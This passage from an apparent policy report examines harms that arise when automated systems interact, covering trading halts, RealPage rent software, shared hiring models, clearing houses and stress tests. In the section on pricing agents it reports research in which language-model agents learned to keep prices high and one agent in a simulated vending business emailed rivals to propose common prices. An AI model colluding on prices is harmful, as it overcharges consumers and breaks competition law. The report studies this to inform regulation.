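Exchanges began phasing in price bands for individual shares in April 2013, according to the SEC. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains how the bands work. Trades in a large company's shares must normally stay within 5% of a reference price, which is roughly the share's average price over the last five minutes. If the reference price is $40, the share can trade only between $38 and $42. If buyers' or sellers' best offers stay at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading stops everywhere for at least five minutes. These rules would have prevented anyone from selling an Accenture share for one cent.

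Brokers' checks work earlier, before orders reach an exchange. A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes. In London in May 2022, similar checks stopped only part of a mistaken order. A Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, but the rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices briefly plunged.

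A broker's check works for a fault inside one firm but cannot detect interaction between firms, because each broker sees only its own customers' orders. If 40 brokers each allow their customers to sell $100 million of a bond in an hour, the market can receive $4 billion of sales without any broker exceeding its limit.

Price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when American share prices fell sharply as the market opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally set a fund's price by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange had delayed the opening of nearly half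 of the underlying securities, so dealers could not tell what many funds were worth. They offered to buy less, and fund prices fell until trading in the funds also stopped.

The halts then slowed the recovery. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* explains that Arca, an exchange where many of these funds trade, limited how far a fund's price could move when trading resumed. A fund priced far below its proper value could therefore return to it only in steps, sometimes with another halt between them.

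Some market participants told the SEC that the bands had prevented many mistaken trades, while others thought a five-minute pause was too short for the underlying shares to settle. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, argued that the bands "did work" and blamed other flaws in the trading rules. ICI had an interest in showing that the funds were not at fault, but the evidence on Arca's rules partly supports its argument. Gerig and Murphy also found that trading was 21 times as likely to pause in the quarter of funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely as in the quarter that followed it least. The pauses were therefore concentrated among the funds investors would use to leave the whole market quickly.

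A badly designed trading halt can cause the fall it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The markets closed early twice in four days, and the authorities dropped the rule.

### Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high

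Pricing programs can also interact in a way that keeps prices too high. This is harder to notice than a flash crash because there is no sudden price movement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues demonstrated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They put two simple learning programs in a simulated market. In each round, both programs chose a price, saw the result and adjusted. The programs began with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate and remembered only the last round's prices. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. On a scale where competitive profits are 0% and monopoly profits are 100%, the programs' profits typically ended up between 70% and 90%.

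The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. The programs had learned a pattern in which undercutting was unprofitable, although nobody had programmed it and they had made no agreement. With four sellers, the figure was still 56%.

The main objection is that this learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 400,000 rounds would take almost 1,100 years, and real markets would change long before then. Language models largely remove that objection. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used GPT-4 to set prices in a similar market and told it to maximise long-run profit. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small differences in wording that a shopkeeper might consider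 unimportant also changed what customers paid. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

Newer work has made the problem harder to define. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, proves that prices can approach the monopoly level even if neither seller punishes the other for cutting prices. One seller uses a standard learning program, and the other draws its prices from a fixed random pattern that never responds to anything. If the pattern includes enough high prices, the first seller's program learns that a high price earns the most. A regulator that banned only programs that punish price cuts would miss this case.

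In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar in financial trading. Simulated traders earned more than they would have under competition, in some cases because they had learned to punish aggressive rivals and in others because they had learned from a few bad results to avoid aggressive trades. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported a more familiar kind of collusion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending machine, emailed competing agents to propose common prices, which they adopted.

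Most of this evidence comes from simulations with a few sellers and stable demand. Assad, Clark and colleagues instead studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. That fits the simulations, but the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used software, and some stations may have bought it from the same vendor.

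Competition law generally prohibits agreements to raise prices, not high prices themselves. The emails in the vending-machine simulation would look like evidence of an ordinary cartel if people had sent them. But if two programs arrive separately at the same high price, there is no agreement to prosecute. Authorities can at least investigate the vendor when a single program sets rents for many landlords.

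### The fallacy of composition

A market can be unsafe even if every program in it has passed a safety test. To assume otherwise is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of thinking that what is true of each part must be true of the whole. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett et al., 2009) applies this point to banks. A bank that sells assets when prices fall makes itself safer, but if all banks sell, prices fall further and all of them become weaker.

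For example, ten funds might hold the same bond. One sells if the price has dropped by 2% from its starting level, another if it has dropped by 4%, and so on up to 20%. Each sale pushes the price down by another two percentage points. If a tester exposes each fund separately to a 2% fall, nine do nothing and one sells, which takes the total fall to 4%. In a market with all ten, the same 2% fall sets off every sale in turn, and the price ends 22% lower.

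Safeguards can fail in the same way. On 24 August 2015, delaying the opening of volatile shares and halting collapsing funds were each reasonable, but the two safeguards worked badly together. Exchanges therefore have to test their safeguards together, as well as the programs that trade there.

### What a hub can interrupt

In the example of the ten funds, an exchange that paused trading after a 10% fall could prevent half of the sales if new buyers arrived during the pause. It would not have to decide which fund was to blame. Amazon and the wholesaler in the pharmacy example could also interrupt harm without assigning blame. A duty to do so can therefore be justified even when a hub has done nothing wrong, as long as the harmful activity passes through it and it can recognise trouble from a simple sign, such as a sudden change in price or the number of orders.

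The interruption must also do less damage than it prevents. Five seconds without E-mini trading did very little harm, but a wholesaler that stopped all deliveries for a day would cause the shortage it was trying to avoid. Limiting unusual orders would be safer there than a complete halt.

Steadily high prices need a different remedy, because a marketplace cannot tell from a price alone whether sellers have stopped competing. It can instead reward price cuts. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showed that a marketplace could weaken collusion between learning programs by displaying sellers more prominently when they cut prices. A marketplace that earns a percentage of every sale may not want lower prices, so a regulator might have to require such a rule, or at least check that the ranking does not favor high prices.

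The bond sell-off from the opening section would be harder to interrupt than the flash crash. Investors trade most corporate bonds through dealers and several electronic platforms, so a pause on one platform could send sellers to another. A single model provider could stop only its own customers, some of whom might have been about to buy. For this kind of harm, trading platforms are better candidates for a duty than model providers, provided that the platforms' supervisors make them pause and reopen together.

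## Shared models and shared pricing software: harm that passes through one hub

In the simulations where pricing programs learned to keep prices high, the sellers had no supplier in common. But many American landlords got their rent recommendations from one software company, RealPage, so the authorities could change how all of them set rents by changing that company's product. A similar remedy may be less effective when many organisations use one AI model, because models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

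### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage is the largest supplier of rent-setting software for American apartment buildings. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that two RealPage products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, relied on confidential records from competing landlords. The records covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and came from other software landlords use to run their buildings. RealPage used them both to train its models and to calculate each recommended rent. The rent for a two-bedroom apartment could therefore reflect leases a nearby rival had just signed.

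The Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case the following January. They alleged that each landlord had made two unlawful agreements with RealPage, one to share confidential data and one to use software that both sides knew would align rents. Neither claim depended on the landlords talking to one another, although the Department alleged that some also discussed pricing at RealPage's user meetings. They also alleged that RealPage had monopolised the software market, because a rival without the pooled data could not compete.

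The Department also objected to software rules called guardrails. One used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each rent. The software would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. Suppose the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling $1,800. If a building has so many empty apartments that $1,340 would be the best rent, the software recommends $1,400. If demand justifies $1,860, it recommends $1,860. When all the landlords in an area have floors based on one another's rents, the software never advises any of them to be the first to make a deep cut.

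### What the software did to rents

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, December 2024) estimates that nearly one in four multifamily apartments had a rent set with RealPage's software. It puts the cost of coordination at an average of $70 a month for each affected apartment, or $3.8 billion a year.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) sets out the method, which starts from how renters respond to prices. If one building raises its rent by 1%, demand for its apartments falls by about 4.8%, because renters can choose another building. If every building does so, demand falls by only about 1.9%. The economists assumed that landlords using the software behave partly as a group, so they moved the estimate from 4.8% towards 1.9% in proportion to the software's market share. With a share of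 one quarter, demand falls by about 4.1%. Under the textbook pricing rule for a profit-maximising seller, this weaker response to price would raise a rent of $1,500 by about $73.

The economists assumed coordination from the start, so this calculation estimates what coordination would cost if it happened and is not evidence that it did.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested the assumption with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. They modelled how renters choose between buildings, then tested whether the rents were better explained by users of the software competing or by their maximising joint profits. The joint-profit explanation fitted better for landlords using the same software, but not for landlords using different software. This is some evidence that the shared supplier was responsible, since a general change in the housing market should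 have affected both groups.

The size of the effect is less certain. The paper's estimate is $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year, but in slides from the same month Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) put the monthly figure at $53. They also caution that their test is "not forensic evidence" of price fixing. The software also had a legitimate benefit, because it made rents respond faster to the market and so lowered them in downturns. The White House economists took their figures on renters' behaviour from an earlier version of this research, so the two estimates do not independently confirm each other.

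Rents could also have risen without any coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, that landlords who know more about the market may charge different rents even while they compete. They set out a way to separate this effect from collusion.

### The settlements

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. Newsday reports that it did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms are:

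- When it calculates a rent, the software can use public data and the landlord's own records, but generally not a competitor's confidential data.
- RealPage can train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease.
- The software must be able to go below the floor by the same percentage as it can go above the ceiling, and the landlord chooses that percentage.
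- RealPage cannot require or reward landlords for accepting its recommendations.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the software's code.

The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four. As an exception, if a building has less than two years of records, RealPage can use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. Even then, it cannot use the same data for two competing owners in one area, because a common input could align their rents.

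Critics consider the settlement too weak. The antitrust lawyer Lee Hepner, quoted in Common Dreams, objects that fixing prices with public data "is still price fixing". According to its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the Justice Department received eight public comments and kept the settlement's terms. Whether the critics are right depends partly on why rents rose. The limits on data should bring rents down if landlords charged more because they could see their rivals' private leases. But if the software in effect priced thousands of apartments as though they had one owner, it might be able to do much the same using advertised rents.

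Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a Tennessee court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Spread over 4.2 million apartments, the money comes to about $86 each before legal fees. A renter overpaying by $25 a month would have overpaid by that much in less than four months.

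American courts treat ordinary price fixing as automatically illegal, but the Tennessee court had decided to weigh the arrangement's actual effects on competition, which made the renters' case harder to win. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court's reasons included that the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and did not always follow the software. These are weak reasons for leniency when a hub is involved, since a shared supplier can make direct communication unnecessary.

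Other cases continue. In September 2026, a group of states argued that the federal deal did not end their claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia's case was due to go to a jury in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date.

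### One duty on RealPage or many on landlords

Suppose 60 landlords in a city use RealPage's software and a court orders one of them to stop sharing data. RealPage still has records from the other 59, and their rents hardly change. The landlord that stopped may lose money, because it now prices its apartments with less information than its rivals. A court would have to stop most of the 60 from sharing data to make much difference, whereas a single order against RealPage would change the software for all of them.

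RealPage is also the only party that can carry out some of the duties. A landlord sees a recommended rent but not whose leases contributed to it, and cannot retrain the model or remove a guardrail.

The Justice Department's settlement with one landlord, Pinnacle, shows this limit. Pinnacle agreed not to use outside software that relies on other landlords' confidential data. But it cannot check this itself, so it must get a certificate from the software's vendor, as the Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains. If Pinnacle uses outside software without a certificate, it will have a monitor.

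Duties on landlords are still useful because the RealPage settlement binds only RealPage. Landlords could all move to another vendor that pools their data, or coordinate by phone. Pinnacle therefore promised not to use competitors' confidential data from any source, and not to agree with rival managers on which software to use.

### A better tool and worse hires

RealPage's software connected landlords by pooling their data. A shared AI model can affect many organisations at once even if it keeps each customer's data separate. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

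A flaw in a shared tool can reach every user. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing a tool can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. If employers replace their own judgement with a more accurate shared tool, they can hire worse people overall.

For example, two companies each want to hire one person, and there are three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. Each company's own reviewers rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A shared tool is more accurate, ranking that candidate first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%. The companies choose in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked person still available.

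If both companies use the tool, they miss the outstanding candidate only when the tool ranks that person last, which happens 15% of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the first company misses the candidate 40% of the time. The second company then chooses between the outstanding candidate and an ordinary one, and its reviewers get this wrong 30% of the time. Because the second company's reviewers judge independently, both companies miss the candidate only 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3).

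The companies will still both choose the tool. The table shows one company's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | The other company uses its own reviewers | The other company uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| This company uses its own reviewers | 44% | 42.25% |
| This company uses the shared tool | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Each company has a better chance if it adopts the tool, whatever the other company does. But if both adopt it, each has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if neither does.

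Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers two companies and requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the company that hires second must do better when the first company used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however good the reviewers are, there is some more accurate tool that both companies will adopt even though together they would do better with the reviewers.

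The loss may be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three companies, each company's result falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing a tool does no harm or even helps. The benefit of a much better tool can also outweigh the harm from sharing it. If the tool in the example ranked the outstanding candidate last only 5% of the time, both companies should use it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a "grave risk" to overall welfare in that model.

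Lower average quality is therefore a fairly weak reason to regulate a shared model. A stronger reason is the model's effect on the people it rejects, which an average can hide.

### Rejected by all ten employers

As with the five employers in the opening section, sharing a model adds no mistakes but concentrates them on the same people. If ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant with probability 0.1 and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If they share one model, the chance is one in ten. With independent errors, about 65% of suitable applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost all get past at least one employer. With one model, only 10% are wrongly rejected, but all ten employers reject them.

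Ten different models, each with a 10% error rate, can still make some of the same errors. They might all reject the 4% of suitable applicants whose CVs have an unusual layout, and make unrelated mistakes about everyone else.

| How the ten employers screen applicants | Chance that all ten wrongly reject a suitable applicant |
|---|---|
| Ten models with independent errors | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten models that all reject the same 4% | 1 in 25 |
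| One shared model | 1 in 10 |

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for classifying images, speech and text, three for each, on 11 datasets. In every setting, all three systems failed on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The study did not cover job applications, and some of the shared failures may have been on cases that are hard for any system, such as a blurred photograph.

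Improving one system often did not reduce the errors that all the systems shared. Amazon reduced its system's errors on one set of texts by 2.5% in a year, but the number of texts that every system got wrong did not fall. Amazon had corrected mistakes on texts that at least one competitor already classified correctly. A provider can therefore meet a duty to lower its error rate without helping the people whom every system fails.

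### Different companies, the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

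Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. The researchers also cite a parallel study by Goel and colleagues, which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

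Some of this agreement may be harmless. Kim and colleagues note that one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than the others, so good models would tend to choose it. If the answer key contains a mistake, accurate models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. But an applicant whom several models misjudge in the same way still has a practical problem, whatever the reason for the agreement.

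The researchers then simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer used a model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all 20 had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people and excluded the other 75%. If they had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have been excluded. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the exclusion was unfair.

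Monoculture looked better when each employer had one job to fill and kept making offers until someone accepted. Employers hired about the same number of people however they ranked them. When every employer used the same model, successful applicants had more offers to choose from and got jobs they liked better. People who could send many applications also had less of an advantage. Someone who applied for 30 jobs was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied for one when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely under a single model. These benefits go to applicants whom the model ranks highly or who apply for few jobs, but not to a suitable person whom it always ranks near the bottom.

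Shared errors limit what a duty on any one provider can achieve. In the example of the ten models, suppose one provider corrects its model to read unusual CVs. The affected applicants can now get through at one employer, but the other nine still reject them. In the bond sell-off, where most investors rely on three or four models, correcting one would leave the customers of the others selling. A provider that tests only its own model also cannot find out which of its errors other models share.

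### Testing, reporting and deliberate variation

A regulator could require providers to run their models on the same questions and submit the answers, then check those answers for common failures. This can take little extra work, because many models already answer the same questions in public benchmarks. Kim and colleagues urge the organisations that run benchmarks to track correlations continuously. They also note that New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that researchers have rarely studied how errors coincide across models or employers.

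Tests for a particular use cost more, since people have to decide the right answers. Kim and colleagues labelled 450 pairs of CVs and jobs by hand. Having another AI model mark the answers would save money but could hide shared errors, because the same study found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models that share their errors. The regulator would also have to keep some questions secret, or providers could train their models to pass.

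Providers and software vendors could also report their market share for each use. A provider with 15% of all business customers might supply 70% of the employers that screen CVs by computer, and only the second figure would show the danger. Vendors would have to disclose which model is inside their products, and both vendors and providers would have to find out how customers use what they sell. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so they should report it to the regulator and not to one another. Market shares alone can still mislead, because ten providers with 10% each look diverse even if all their models reject the same people.

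The most direct remedy is to vary the screening deliberately. If each of the ten employers had a person read a random tenth of the applications its model rejects, an applicant rejected by all ten models would have a 65% chance that at least one employer reads their application. If the readers recognise suitable applicants, the share of suitable applicants rejected by all ten employers would fall from 4% to 1.4%. An employer whose model rejects 750 of 1,000 applicants would have 75 more applications to read, most of them from people the model was right to reject. At ten minutes each, that would take about 12 hours.

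Employers could instead ask a second model to review the rejections, which would take almost no staff time but would help only if it made different errors from the first. A provider could build random variation into its model, but an employer might then struggle to explain why it treated two equally good applicants differently. Few employers would choose any of these measures, because they would bear the whole burden while much of the benefit went to applicants who ended up working elsewhere. A regulator would probably have to require variation from all ten.

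## Clearing houses and system-wide tests: hubs that manage links between others

Employers that share a hiring model may have no dealings with one another, but financial firms owe each other money. Since the late nineteenth century, some markets have put a company called a clearing house between firms to manage those debts. It is the best precedent for using a hub against interaction harm, because it can stop one firm's failure from spreading to the others.

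### Five firms and one clearing house

When two firms agree a trade, the clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones, becoming the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. Rehlon and Nixon, in *Central counterparties*, explain that every promise the clearing house makes to one member is therefore matched by a promise from another. As long as everyone pays, it neither gains nor loses when prices move.

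Suppose five firms all trade with one another. Each has four partners, so there are ten links. With a clearing house, each firm has one link. The table shows what the firms owe, in millions of pounds.

| Firm | Owes the other firms | The other firms owe it | With a clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 12 | Pays 4 |
| B | 17 | 13 | Pays 4 |
| C | 16 | 18 | Receives 2 |
| D | 15 | 14 | Pays 1 |
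| E | 11 | 18 | Receives 7 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 9 paid in, 9 paid out |

Firm B owes £12 million to C and £5 million to D. If B fails without a clearing house, C and D could lose £17 million between them, and either might then be unable to pay E. With a clearing house, the shortfall is only £4 million, and the clearing house still has to pay C and E in full.

### Who pays when a member fails

The clearing house collects money in advance to cover such shortfalls. Each member deposits initial margin, which should cover the likely losses while the clearing house disposes of a failed member's trades. LCH, a London clearing house, uses ten years of market data to estimate those losses for interest-rate contracts, according to its *Our Risk Management Philosophy*. Members also pay variation margin, usually every day. Those whose trades have lost value pay the amount of the fall, and the clearing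 house passes it to those whose trades have gained, so losses cannot build up for months.

Members also contribute to a shared default fund. At LCH, losses fall in this order:

1. the failed member's margin
2. the failed member's contribution to the default fund
3. some of the clearing house's own capital
4. the surviving members' contributions to the default fund.

Many clearing houses can then demand more money from the surviving members, up to a limit. As a last resort, LCH can cut what it pays to members whose trades have gained since the failure.

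If disposing of a failed member's trades costs £100 million, the member's margin might cover £70 million, its contribution £10 million and the clearing house's capital £5 million. The surviving members would lose the other £15 million. Because the clearing house pays before they do, it has a reason to demand enough margin. The survivors have a reason to help it sell the trades for a good price, and LCH strengthens that reason by dividing any auction losses according to how each member bid.

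### Lehman's $9 trillion of swaps

In 2008 LCH cleared about half of the world's interest-rate swaps between banks. In a typical swap, one side pays a fixed interest rate and the other a variable one. Lehman Brothers had 66,390 swaps at LCH, with interest calculated on a total of $9 trillion, far more than anyone stood to lose. CCP Global's *The Lehman Case* puts Lehman's initial margin at $2 billion.

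At 9:15 a.m. on 15 September, LCH declared Lehman in default and cut off its access to trading. By 9:40, according to Financial News, six traders from other member banks had begun to hedge the portfolio by making new trades that would gain if Lehman's trades lost value. LCH then auctioned the trades to its members in five lots, one for each main currency, and finished on 3 October. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) reports that LCH did not use the default fund. LCH needed only 35% of the initial margin Lehman had posted with it across all markets.

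Most of Lehman's derivatives had not gone through a clearing house, and settling those took years, partly because the two sides of each contract had to agree on its value. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of clearing, since clearing houses tend to handle standard contracts, which are easier to price and sell. LCH and CCP Global, a trade body for clearing houses, also had an interest in presenting the episode as a success. But LCH protected its other members from losses from the default, and in 2009 G20 leaders agreed that all standard derivatives should go through clearing houses.

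### The cost of putting everyone's risk in one place

That decision moved more risk into a few companies. *Central clearing* (2015), a study from BIS, the bank that serves central banks, reports that two clearing houses handled nearly 60% of the cleared volume in one international survey at the end of 2014. It calls such networks "robust-yet-fragile" because they absorb small shocks well but can spread a very large one. The biggest banks are members of many clearing houses and also lend to them and hold their cash, so a crisis that disables several banks could weaken a clearing house's defences just when it needs them.

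Clearing houses failed in Paris in 1974, in Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and in Hong Kong after the 1987 stock market crash, when the city's stock and futures exchanges closed for four days.

The United States has responded by designating the most important ones. The Federal Reserve lists eight payment, settlement and clearing companies that the Financial Stability Oversight Council has named, including the clearing arm of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve can give them accounts. It can also lend to them, but only in "unusual or exigent circumstances", after a majority vote of its board and consultation with the Treasury Secretary, and if they cannot borrow enough elsewhere. Because Congress wrote down the conditions, this support is more open than the implicit guarantee for large banks, but it may still encourage members to worry less about the clearing house's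 safety.

In return, a designated company must give its supervisor 60 days' notice of any change that could materially affect its risks, and the supervisor can block the change. In an emergency, the company can make the change first and report it within 24 hours. A similar rule for a widely used AI model would let the provider fix a security flaw immediately but give supervisors two months to examine a major new version.

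Margin can also make a crisis worse. When prices swing more, clearing houses usually demand more initial margin. IFR's *Clearing volumes boom as LCH navigates turmoil* notes that firms short of cash may sell assets to pay it. Those sales move prices further, which can lead to more margin demands.

### One electricity trader

In September 2018, one trader's losses used up about two-thirds of a default fund at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. The trader, Einar Aas, had bet on the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices. FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018) reports that the largest daily change in that gap since 2011 had been €1.60. On 10 September it moved by €5.56, and Aas could not meet the margin call.

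After an auction with only four invited bidders, a loss of €114 million remained. Nasdaq paid €7 million of it and the other members paid €107 million. Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reports that Nasdaq had increased the fund from €74 million in March to €166 million on 1 September. The March amount would not have covered the loss.

The system worked in that it needed no public money, but companies that had never dealt with Aas paid for almost all of a loss that his own margin should have covered. Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined the clearing house 300 million kronor, mainly for weak checks on its members' finances and for errors in calculating margin (*Warning and administrative fine*, 2021). It later clarified that it had not established that the margin errors caused the losses (Finansinspektionen, 2021).

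### Nickel, March 2022

The price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) more than tripled between Friday 4 and Tuesday 8 March 2022. Traders who had bet on a lower price were buying to limit their losses, which pushed the price even higher. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) reports record margin calls of $3.5 billion on Friday, then $5.1 billion on Monday morning, another record. Early on Tuesday the price passed $100,000 a tonne, then fell to about $80,000. Margin calls based on $80,000 would have totalled about $20 billion, and several members would probably have defaulted.

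The exchange stopped trading at 8:15 a.m. and cancelled all of that day's trades. This protected members that could not have paid, at the expense of traders who had sold nickel at the higher prices. One of them, the investment firm Elliott, sued. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) reports that Elliott lost its appeal.

The exchange could have acted much sooner. Its automatic price bands should have slowed the rise, but at 4:49 a.m. junior staff in Hong Kong switched them off. They had been trained to let genuine trades through, and senior managers in London did not know about the switch-off. The exchange also could not see large positions that traders held privately, outside its market. The FCA found that the interaction between those positions and trading on the exchange was the largest cause of the price swings. The exchange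 now collects weekly reports on such positions.

### How much one firm adds to the danger

A clearing house knows only about the trades it handles, so economists have also tried to estimate a firm's effect on the whole system from market prices. A well-known measure is delta-CoVaR, which Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, built from value at risk. A firm's 99% value at risk over a week is the loss that it exceeds in only one week in 100. CoVaR is the same figure for the whole financial system, given the condition of one firm. The measure is then:

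ΔCoVaR = CoVaR when the firm is in distress − CoVaR when the firm is in its median state

Here "distress" means the firm's loss equals its own value at risk. Suppose the financial system has a one in 100 chance of losing more than 4% of its value when a bank has an ordinary week, and the same chance of losing more than 6.5% when the bank is in distress. The bank's delta-CoVaR is the difference, 2.5 percentage points.

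Unlike the Basel score, delta-CoVaR can detect firms that are dangerous because they behave alike. If a large fund split into ten identical small ones, each would have the same delta-CoVaR as the original, because all ten would still lose money at the same time. That would make the measure useful for assessing investment firms that rely on the same AI model.

But delta-CoVaR measures association, not cause. A small fund that holds the same bonds as everyone else can score high even if its failure would hurt nobody. The estimate also depends on rare events, since the worst 1% of weeks in 20 years of data is only about ten weeks. AI models change far too quickly for anyone to build up such a record. Even with a reliable value, a regulator would not know how the losses spread or which link to cut.

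### Testing everyone's plans together

The Bank of England tried a more direct method in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it began in 2023. It gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses the same imaginary crisis, with sharp movements in interest rates and asset prices over ten days. Each firm described what it would do. The Bank combined the answers, worked out how the firms' actions would affect one another, and went back to the firms for a second round.

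The exercise tested for the fallacy of composition, the assumption that if every firm's plan is safe, the whole system is too. Suppose three funds each plan to borrow £2 billion from the same bank in a crisis, but the bank plans to lend only £2 billion in total. Each fund's plan looks sound to a supervisor who reviews it separately, but together the funds are £4 billion short. They have to sell bonds, which lowers prices and leads to more margin calls.

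The Bank reported a mismatch of this kind in November 2024. Some funds expected to borrow more than the banks were willing to lend. In the exercise, the market for British government bonds held up, partly because pension funds had larger reserves after a crisis in 2022, but the market for sterling corporate bonds came under severe strain because it had too few buyers. The exercise took well over a year, and its results depend on firms predicting their own behaviour honestly and correctly.

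A test of AI systems could avoid part of this problem by running the programs themselves. A regulator could put copies of several firms' trading agents in a simulated market and repeat a crisis thousands of times with small changes. It would need access to the firms' instructions and data as well as the underlying models, because two agents built on the same model can behave differently.

### What an effective hub needs

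These cases suggest four conditions for a hub that can limit interaction harm:

- **Sight of the links:** it knows who depends on whom, and by how much.
- **Power over the links:** it can change their terms or cut them.
- **Funds for losses:** it has collected money before anything goes wrong.
- **Authority to halt:** it can stop the activity quickly, and its staff know when to do so.

LCH met all four conditions when Lehman failed. In the nickel crisis, the exchange had the authority to halt trading but could not see enough of the links, and its night staff had no clear instructions. The Bank of England's exercise gave the Bank a better view of the links but did not create a fund to cover losses.

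No obvious candidate in AI currently meets all four conditions. The table includes agent marketplaces, where AI agents find one another and make deals for their users, and registries, which would record who is responsible for each agent.

| Candidate | Sight of the links | Power over the links | Funds for losses | Authority to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its own customers' requests | Can change its model or close accounts | None set aside for this | Only for models it runs itself |
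| Agent marketplace | Deals on its platform | Can set the terms of trade | Could require deposits | Yes, but agents may go elsewhere |
| Payment network | Payments, but often not the reasons for them | Can refuse payments | For some failures to pay | Payments only |
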